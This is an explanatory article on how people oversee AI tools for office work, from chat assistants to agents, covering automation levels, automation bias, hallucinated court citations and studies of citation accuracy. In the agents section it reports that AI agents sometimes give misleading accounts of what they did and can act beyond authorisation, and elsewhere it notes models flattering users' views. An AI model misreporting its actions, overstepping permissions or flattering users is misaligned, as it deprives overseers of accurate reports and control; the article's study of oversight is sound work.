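# Human oversight of AI tools for knowledge work, from chat assistants to autonomous agents

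## What is human oversight, and what are the four generations of tools?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means monitoring an AI system, judging what it does, and correcting, stopping or reversing it when something goes wrong. The idea is older than AI; people have supervised automatic machinery in aircraft, factories and nuclear plants for decades. It now matters in offices too, because lawyers, analysts, programmers and administrators use tools built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. The first widely used tools of this kind answered questions. Newer ones search the web, read a person's mail, edit files and carry out whole tasks. Checking a paragraph is a rather different job from supervising a program that sends emails, and calling both "oversight" causes a lot of confusion.

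Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a fuller definition, which twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields developed after a 2025 seminar. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job and prepare a person for it; a colleague who happens to spot a wrong figure in a report is not overseeing the system. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and milder, so having a reviewer present is not enough. Overseers also need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to do something about it. Gaube and colleagues warn that when overseers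 have responsibility without control, the organisation has only an illusion of human control.

That definition was written with high-risk uses in mind, such as hospitals, where the person using the tool and the person overseeing it are often different people. For example, a radiologist reads the scan with the AI's help and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also distinguishes a system's user from its oversight personnel. With office tools, one person usually does both jobs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that chat companies tell their users to check the answers and newer tools ask their users for permission, so users have to oversee the tool while trying to get their work done. (This is a position paper that argues from other people's research, and two of the three work at Hugging Face, a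 company that hosts AI models.) *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that many more people will do this less critical, everyday kind of oversight.

The user is rarely the only overseer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three types of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In systemic oversight, someone looks at patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts. In an office, an analyst might do the first, the IT department the second, and the compliance officer the third.

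### Four moments

People can oversee an AI tool before it starts work, while it works, at each action, or afterwards. Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to chase unpaid invoices. Before the tool starts, the finance manager can decide which ledger it may read and whether it may send email, and review the steps it proposes. While it runs, she can watch and interrupt. She can also require it to ask her permission before sending each email. Or she can review the emails it sent the next morning.

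Suppose the tool has prepared a stern letter to a customer who paid last week. A ban on sending stops the letter even if nobody has thought about this customer. When she watches the tool work, she can stop the letter if she happens to be looking at the time. When she must approve each action, she can stop it if she checks the payment before she clicks. If she reviews the work the next morning, the letter has already gone, but it is still worth apologising and fixing the ledger for next month.

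Researchers divide oversight by timing in slightly different ways. *Secure human oversight of AI* distinguishes system design, run time and inspection afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous control, and add a useful test of whether the person can still step in before the output takes effect. Elapsed time hardly matters for this test, since a draft left in a folder overnight can still be corrected in time, while an email sent ten seconds ago cannot.

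### In the loop and on the loop

A person is commonly said to be "in the loop" when the system cannot proceed without them, and "on the loop" when it runs by itself while they watch and can step in.

Baum and Laux treat this as a causal question and ask whether the process would still produce an output without the person. If it would not, the person was in the loop, a role they compare to a gate. If it would, but the person had the power to prevent, change or override the result, the person was on the loop, which they compare to a switch. A compulsory signature is therefore a gate, even if signing has become routine. Because "human in the loop" describes a person's position in a chain of events and not how well they do the job, it still applies to someone who presses "approve" all day without reading.

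A person's role in oversight also depends on the process. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that requires its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for the lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence the braking only by adjusting the settings in advance. An office tool that requires approval to send mail but edits files freely also combines different levels of oversight.

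Researchers disagree somewhat about which of these counts as oversight. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight", in the legal sense of the European Union's AI Act, for people on the loop who are prepared and able to intervene effectively. Mitchell and colleagues count the human in the loop as a common form of oversight. The broader usage seems more practical for office tools, since the person who approves an email is usually also the only one who can stop it. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, and regard this as a problem for designers to solve.

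### The four generations

AI tools for knowledge work fall into four kinds based on what they can access, which largely determines what a person has to check. The four kinds arrived in roughly the following order.

The chat generation began for most people in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The original version had access only to what the user typed or pasted in and what its model had learned in training. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the technology company Tencent and several universities, describes knowledge stored this way as quick to use but lossy, fixed once training ends, and difficult to audit. ChatGPT could not alter anything outside the conversation, so users only had to check its text, but even that was harder than it sounds. Mitchell and colleagues note that earlier AI systems typically gave a single prediction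 or risk score, whereas a long answer or a piece of code often has no single correct version to compare it with.

Retrieval means looking up documents or web pages and giving them to the model so that it can use and cite them in its answer. Search assistants that use retrieval, such as Microsoft's Bing Chat, reached the public in 2023. They still changed nothing outside the conversation, but readers now also had to judge whether the sources were good and whether they supported the sentences that cited them.

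Workspace integration connected the assistant to a person's or company's mail, files, calendar and business applications. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which went on sale to large companies in November 2023, could summarise a client's affairs from material the user had forgotten or never knew they could open. It also wrote drafts inside the user's applications. The user had to work out which documents the summary was based on and who should be allowed to see the result.

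An agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps with tools to reach a goal a person has set. OpenAI's Operator (January 2025) worked a web browser. Anthropic's Claude Code (February 2025) edits software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and the same company's Claude Cowork (January 2026) works in a similar way on office files. Each use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message, is an action, and a task can involve many actions. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents can silently delete files, leak sensitive information and make unauthorised payments, and that they produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Users can't rely on the agent's closing message either, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. Users therefore have reason to check whether the files and applications ended up in the intended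 state. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers who test agents now check this too, whereas they used to score the answer.

| Generation | What the tool can read | What it can change | What a person must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (ChatGPT, 2022) | What the user types or pastes | Nothing outside the conversation | Whether the answer is true and fits the question |
| Retrieval (Bing Chat, 2023) | Also web pages or a document collection | Nothing outside the conversation | Also whether the sources are sound and support the claims |
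| Workspace integration (Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023) | Also the user's mail, files and calendar | Drafts and documents in the user's applications | Also what the tool drew on, and who may see the result |
| Agents (Operator and Claude Code, 2025; Claude Cowork, 2026) | Whatever its permissions reach | Files, websites, accounts and running systems | Also the steps it took and the state it left behind |

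This sequence is a slightly simplified description of what happened. Zhang and colleagues divide the same years differently, putting "workspaces" after the first agents. They use the word for a lasting environment of files, terminals and browsers for the agent to work in, while the table uses it for a connection to somebody's mail and documents. The kinds of tool also overlap, and the older ones still exist. ChatGPT later gained web search, connections to outside files and mail, and an agent mode, so a user can now ask a harmless question and delegate a task in the same window. A product's current permissions are therefore a better guide than its name to how much checking it needs.

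### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers had to think about sharing work between people and computers long before any of this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They proposed ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. The middle of the scale is the part that matters most for office tools:

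- At level 5 the computer recommends one course and carries it out if the human approves.
- At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and then goes ahead.
- At level 7 it acts, and necessarily informs the human afterwards.

A tool that asks permission before each email is at level 5. One that shows a countdown and then sends is at level 6, and one that sends and leaves a note is at level 7.

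Sheridan later wrote, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but he says the original report never set out to give any. Sheridan (2014), *Automation as alien*, an article for air traffic controllers and pilots that has a nine-step version of the scale, makes the same point about staying "in the loop": the choice is between levels rather than between yes and no. Baum and Laux partly disagree. They think something changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, because if the person doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. For a busy reviewer this is surely the more important observation, because it determines whether the tool acts while she is away.

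A single scale also doesn't show which part of a job the computer has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The paper also notes that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

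The four generations match these functions fairly well, though not in the order listed. Chat tools started with the second function, analysis. The user gathered the material and pasted it in, the model analysed it, and the user decided and acted, perhaps on the model's suggestion. Retrieval automated the gathering, at least for public sources and document collections. Workspace integration extended the gathering to private material and began to automate acting, but only by producing drafts. Agents took on deciding, since they choose their own next step, and acting in full. The fit is loose because a chat tool that recommends a course of action already contributes to the decision, but it still shows what the user stops doing at each stage. Someone who reads five reports before asking a chat tool to summarise them can notice when the summary is wrong, but if she lets the tool find the reports,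 she has to go and read them first.

The functions can also be at different levels within one tool. An agent might search files without asking (level 7 or above) but wait for approval before it sends anything (level 5). If a firm describes such an agent only as "supervised", readers can't tell which actions need approval.

### Bainbridge's ironies and automation bias

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that supervision is harder than it looks. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she drew on process plants and aircraft to argue that automation can add to the problems with human operators that its designers hoped to remove. A designer who distrusts the operator automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the rest, usually watching for faults and taking over when one appears.

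An operator needs skill to take over, and skill fades without use. She has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. She also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to pick up what the process was doing. From vigilance experiments going back to 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

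Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look broadly acceptable. She calls this an impossible task where the computer was brought in because human judgement wasn't good enough.

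This is a short theoretical paper about industrial control, and not all of it applies to a law office. Mitchell and colleagues complain that an agent's log contains too many steps to follow, which is the opposite problem from watching a dial that never moves. A lawyer reviewing a contract also has hours, rather than the seconds a pilot has. And checking work is sometimes much faster than doing it, since opening a cited case takes a minute but finding it might have taken all morning. The argument about taking over applies better, because a person who did not build a spreadsheet has no mental picture of it when a formula breaks. Mitchell and colleagues apply the whole argument to agents and conclude that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires, though how much skill office workers lose has to be measured.

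Two of Bainbridge's smaller remarks still apply. She noticed that the people monitoring the new automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. Many of those who now review AI-written contracts likewise learned the trade by writing contracts. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Language models are bad at this because an invented figure looks just like a real one.

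Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It is separate from fading skill and boredom, because even an alert, competent expert can have it on the first case of the day. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish it from anchoring bias, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before they form their own. One remedy they describe is to have reviewers record their own view first. This is awkward with all four generations of tools, because people usually use them to avoid producing the first version themselves.

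## How were chat assistants overseen?

The first chat assistants could only produce text, so a wrong answer had no effect until somebody copied it into a report, sent it to a client or filed it with a court. The only check was the user's own reading. This oversight was strong in one respect, because every answer went through the user, who could take as long as she liked to review it. But she had to find the evidence and do the checking herself, and nobody could tell from the finished document whether she had.

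### What builders and employers added

Builders of chat assistants mostly added warnings. OpenAI put a notice under the ChatGPT text box that the tool can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Its 2023 usage policies also prohibited people from using its models for tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed the result. Neither measure checks the answers themselves, since the warning is the same whether an answer is right or wrong and doesn't help users decide which ones to look up, and the policy works only if somebody arranges the review.

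Employers could restrict how their staff used chat assistants, and some banned them. Samsung did so in May 2023, after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Other employers published lists of approved tools and uses, or told staff to disclose when AI had helped with a document. A ban removes the benefits of the tools along with the risks. A list of approved tools mainly protects confidential information, because it controls what people type in, but an approved tool can still produce a false figure. Disclosure at least lets the next reader know to check the document more carefully.

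Courts were more specific. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against traditional legal sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a newer American court rule that requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. (A hallucination is invented material that appears in a model's output as fact.) These rules are better than a general warning because they specify what to check, but the person checking is often the same person who was short of time.

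### Why reading was a weak check

A chat answer does not itself show that it is correct, so a user of the original ChatGPT who wanted to verify one had to redo part of the work. How much she had to redo depended on the claim. A named case was quick to look up, but checking whether a contract summary had left out anything important meant reading the contract. Checking a claim that no court had ever rejected a certain argument meant doing the entire search she was trying to avoid. Later tools attached citations, which shorten the search for evidence.

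Fluent text also hides errors. A junior colleague's memo usually contains clues about which parts to distrust, such as a vague paragraph or a missing footnote. A language model's prose is equally fluent whether or not the content is right, so a reader who judges answers by how they read will approve wrong ones as well as right ones.

The best-known early experiment on human oversight of chat assistants is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023). It randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and included one task chosen because it was beyond the model's ability. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet that was misleading unless they also read the interview notes carefully. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer,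 compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports an average drop of 19 percentage points on this task and an improvement of up to 40% on tasks within the model's ability.

Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) notes that a journal formally published the paper in March 2026, but the paper tested a model from 2023, and current models might well solve the brand problem. The 19 points also don't estimate the harm in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the task so that the model would fail. The finding about the consultants is more durable. Most could solve this problem without AI, so many of those who got it wrong with GPT-4 presumably had the skill to notice the mistake but didn't.

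### What users say about their own checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked people about their ordinary work instead. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week, almost all of them ChatGPT users, and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each example the worker answered yes or no to whether they had done any critical thinking, and rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves. They reported critical thinking in 555 examples, or 59%. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task were less likely to report it, and workers who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to. (Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools, though this isn't a result that a sales department would have ordered.)

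A survey like this can show what people notice about their own habits and are willing to admit, but not whether they checked well or whether the answers they accepted were wrong. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into the task with putting less thought into it, especially when they liked the answer. They also don't claim that confidence causes the drop in thinking. It may, but the cause could also run the other way, because people who never check never find mistakes and so have little reason to lose confidence. Some of the confidence was probably justified, as when one participant didn't second-guess the tool's spelling.

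The workers' descriptions of how they check are perhaps more useful than the correlation. In written answers, 114 of the 319 workers mentioned comparing the output with outside sources, and 23 mentioned checking the references the AI supplied, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Fifty-six said that finding information had become more work in at least one way because they had to verify the answers. One of them, a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to find relevant laws, complained that it tends to make up information that agrees with whatever point the user is trying to make, and that checking by hand takes valuable time.

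Two newer studies go a little beyond self-report. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combined a survey with seven reasoning questions. People who said AI had reduced their patience with difficult problems tended to do worse on the questions. The correlation was moderate (−0.36), and impatient people may have been worse at such questions even without AI.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They also told participants not to look anything up, which makes this a fair test of checking an assistant by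 reading alone. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the always-right one.

The questions were deliberately hard (students in a trial run got 47% right, roughly what guessing would achieve), and a lawyer knows more about law than a student does about canoes and buoyancy. Still, office work often resembles the version without feedback. Someone who puts a wrong market figure into a slide may never find out. People also don't readily admit that they can't judge an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice does this even when it is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

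### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known failure of this arrangement is a 2023 lawsuit in New York, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a personal injury. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, and Mata's lawyers filed a reply that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. The entry on the case in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such decisions, records that they had used ChatGPT for the research and blamed their limited subscription to a legal research service. Several people could have caught the error:

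- Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, should have looked up each case before putting it in the draft. He did ask ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was.
- Peter LoDuca signed the filing, because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. His signature was supposed to be a separate check, but he had not read the cases.
- Avianca's lawyers searched for the decisions, could not find them, and told the court.
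- The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated, with further false citations inside.

LoDuca's signature was the last chance to stop the error before it took effect. Once the document was filed, Avianca was paying lawyers to look for cases that did not exist. Catching the error did not require much legal skill. Avianca's lawyers did it with an ordinary search, which worked because they used a source other than ChatGPT. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT about its own answer, so his check relied on the same source as the answer.

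Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. According to Charlotin's entry, he punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the cases after others had questioned them, not merely for the initial mistake. Later courts seem to reason similarly. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that concealment, delay and shifting the blame often affected how severe the penalty was.

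Some judges now expect opposing lawyers to check citations too. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings, and in at least two cases refused them fees or relief. This adds a reviewer with a strong motive to find mistakes, but only after filing. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Shay Elbaum's proposal to require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. That would force an honest user to find the case, though *Mata* suggests that someone should also check where the copy came from.

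### The count of court cases

When the story broke, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would stop lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that Charlotin's database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the total at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

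The database covers decisions from many countries in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Most involve false citations. It leaves out every false citation that nobody noticed, and no one knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly, so the total can't be turned into an error rate. Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". (He also sells an automated reference checker, so his commercial interest would run the other way.)

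In the United States and Canada, most court cases with AI hallucinations in the filings involve people representing themselves, not careless lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports a share of 60% for American cases, from an analysis by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) puts the Canadian share at 83%. These people often have no law library and no colleague to ask, so telling them to verify everything is less useful than it sounds. But professionals with plenty of resources make the same mistake, including in consultancy reports, which no opposing counsel reads. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of AI hallucinations*, describes a case at one of the world's largest accounting firms.

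### Would better models solve the problem?

Some evidence suggests that they are doing so. Robert gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a non-peer-reviewed analysis of 50 known quirks of language models. The researchers repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, and found that the new ones almost never cited academic sources that don't exist.

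The fall in court cases is a little less certain than it looks. The database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, but it now has 944 from before 2026 (the latest total minus the 2026 quarters). Charlotin must have found many of the other 254 later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. Droit-inc reports a separate Canadian count that is still rising, from 104 decisions in all of 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026. Even so, models surely invent fewer citations now than they used to.

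Whether a more accurate model makes a user's work safer depends on how carefully she still checks the answers. The rate of errors that get through is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she misses. To take invented figures, if a model gets 10% of answers wrong and a careful user catches nine in ten of those errors, 1% of the answers she uses are wrong. If a new model gets only 2% wrong but she stops checking, 2% are wrong, which is worse than before. A colleague who never checked goes from 10% to 2%. Better models therefore help careless users most. The falling court numbers fit this, because people who file non-existent cases have mostly not looked them up, but those numbers are weak evidence about careful users.

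The survey by Lee and colleagues is consistent with the idea that careful people stop checking, as is Bainbridge's point that it is hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the AI tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, which is rarer with better models. In their first experiment, assistants that had been right four times in a row could then persuade people to accept false answers, although only 24 participants were in that position. None of these studies followed the same professionals for months while their tools improved, so the size of the effect in real offices is unknown.

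The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. In the LawDistrict analysis, 53% of the errors were citations of cases that don't exist, which a quick search exposes, but 26% were false descriptions of real cases, which can only be caught by reading the case. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks in litigation now go beyond invented material. UA.News reports that newer models approve of users' preferences more often than older ones did, which may make them less reliable when a lawyer asks whether her argument is sound.

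A high success rate is a weak defence when the remaining errors end up in the finished work. In the New York case that NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* calls *LeTennier*, a lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate, which did not impress the court.

Feedback helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. An employer could provide it by having an expert check a random sample of AI answers and telling staff how many were wrong. This gets harder as models improve. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of fifty answers has more than a one in three chance of containing no errors, and staff who hear that result will probably check even less.

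## What changed when assistants began to cite sources?

Search assistants such as Bing Chat and Perplexity put numbered links beside their sentences, so a user who wanted to check a claim no longer had to find the evidence herself. This made false claims easier to catch, particularly invented court cases, because she could follow the link and see whether the case was there. But a working link shows only that a page exists, so she still had to read the page to see whether it supported the claim.

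### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose a payroll manager asks an assistant how long her firm must keep wage records. The software first searches for relevant documents, either by keyword or by converting her question into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and looking for documents with similar numbers. It then picks a handful of passages and gives them to the language model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of legal research tools, compares this to an open-book exam. Finally, the tool attaches links. Some models write the links as they write the answer. Other systems produce the answer first and then look for pages that match it, so the links don't show where the answer came from.

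The search can return the wrong document because most retrieval systems look for similar text, which may come from another country or concern a different kind of record. Magesh and colleagues asked one legal tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case by a different judge, with a plaintiff named William Luther. The payroll manager would notice this kind of mistake if she opened the link and the page made clear which country it was about.

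An outdated document is harder to spot. A web page's date, if it has one, doesn't show whether the law has changed since. In another of Magesh and colleagues' examples, the legal tool Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a different case that described the *Casey* test and that no court had overturned. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a real case that seemed to support the answer, and would probably have trusted the answer more.

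The model can also misread the right passage. If firms must keep records for three years after an employee leaves, and the model writes just "three years", the manager will catch the error only if she reads the full sentence rather than scanning for the number. An irrelevant link, such as one to a page about company cars, is the easiest error to catch.

A reader can't find an omission by opening the cited links. Suppose a second law requires firms to keep the same records for six years, and the search missed it. Every link works and every sentence matches its cited page, but the answer is wrong. The manager would find the missing law only by doing her own search or by already knowing the field.

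It is hard to measure how often this happens, but there is some evidence from news. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a study by the British think tank IPPR, which examined more than 2,500 links that four AI tools gave in response to 100 news questions in late 2025. The BBC did not appear in any of the answers from ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. IPPR's *Revealed* attributes such gaps partly to attempts by publishers like the BBC to block AI companies, and partly to licensing deals with other publishers. The answers may not have missed any facts as a result, since other outlets often carry the same story. Still, a reader who opened every link would have had no way to tell that Britain's most popular news source was absent.

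### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers mostly measure the errors that clicking can catch. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for this. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, counting only sentences that make a claim about the outside world. Here is an invented answer about an invented company:

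| Sentence in the answer | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellworth Pumps opened in 1998 and has its head office in Leeds. | Page A gives the year and page B the city | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| It employs 1,200 people. | Page C gives the same number | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Its sales rose by 12% last year. | Page D reports a 12% rise in profits | No | 0 of 1 |
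| It is the largest pump maker in northern England. | No citation | No | None |

Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%. Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Pages A and B each cover only half of their sentence, but both count because together they support all of it.

A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it cited every page on the internet after every sentence, its recall would be high but its precision would be very low. If it cited only page C, its precision would be 100% but its recall would be 25%. For the reader, precision is roughly the chance that a click will lead to support, and recall is how much of the answer she can confirm by clicking. Neither measures whether the answer is true, since page C might have the wrong number of employees, and Pellworth might really be the largest pump maker in the north. An answer could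 also score 100% on both while omitting the company's pending bankruptcy.

### The early audits

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people apply these measures to four search assistants, using 1,450 questions per assistant. The results are now a historical baseline. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%, about the same as for the pump company. Assistants whose answers people rated as more helpful tended to have lower precision (a correlation of −0.96, although across only four systems). Liu and colleagues suspect that some tools copied closely from web pages, which kept the citations accurate but often produced sentences that didn't address the question.

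Specialised tools might do better, since they search a curated collection rather than the open web. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues tested this tool and two from Thomson Reuters on just over 200 legal questions, which they registered in advance to avoid accusations of cherry-picking. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The three tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often, so retrieval seemed to reduce hallucinations.

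LexisNexis's claim could be true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real case cited for the wrong point is potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to spot. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its tests date from the first half of 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version soon after, so the percentages are weak evidence about the products now on sale.

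In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the largest test of everyday assistants, in which professional journalists graded answers about news from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the study covered 2,709 responses in 14 languages. EBU (2025) reports that 45% had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious problems with sourcing and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Much of the sourcing figure came from Gemini. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's responses had a significant sourcing issue, compared with under 25% for each of the others.

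Broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with these assistants for audiences, but their journalists are also well placed to notice when an answer distorts a story. The assistants were improving at the time. ASIS International notes that 37% of responses to questions about BBC news had significant issues, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU was still using the October 2025 figures the following summer, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

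### Deep research reports

Google introduced a "deep research" tool in late 2024, and OpenAI introduced one in February 2025. These tools search repeatedly, read what they find, look for gaps and write a report of several pages with citations throughout. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC tested 14 models on this kind of work, using 130 research questions. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim.

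For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A reader who only glances at a cited page's headline will therefore usually be reassured, even though the page often doesn't support the claim.

Cited claims passed less often when models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two uses of its tools, 79% of its cited claims passed, but with a limit of 150 only 17% did. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. They attribute the drop to models mixing up facts when they have to combine many passages. They tested only two models, but the result is a concern for deep research tools, whose main attraction is how much they read.

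These results may be too harsh. The paper calls its third test "factual accuracy", but a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't contain it. An AI model did the judging, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been meant for only some of them. Other tests have given higher numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The questions, models and rules differed, so the gap doesn't show that citations have got worse. The links in these reports now seem to work nearly always and lead to relevant pages, but the share of cited claims that fail a strict comparison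 with the cited page could be anywhere from a tenth to a half or more, depending on the tool and the test.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined where errors arise in three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, some components search and summarise, others take notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as missing or incomplete links.

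Some of this is easy to improve. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited material and gave it original excerpts instead of notes, citation recall rose by 5%. The study used only 20 research questions, and its AI judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of the sentences they compared, so the percentages are approximate. Still, the study suggests that opening the original page is the right check for readers, because the sentence they are reading may be a summary of a summary.

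### Do people open the links?

As far as anyone has measured, people mostly don't check the sources that assistants cite. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a ChatGPT-based website, which returned answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10%). The study counted moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address as checking, so even fewer may have read the page. Participants earned two dollars for ten questions and had nothing at stake, so people with more at stake, such as a lawyer about to file a brief, may check more often.

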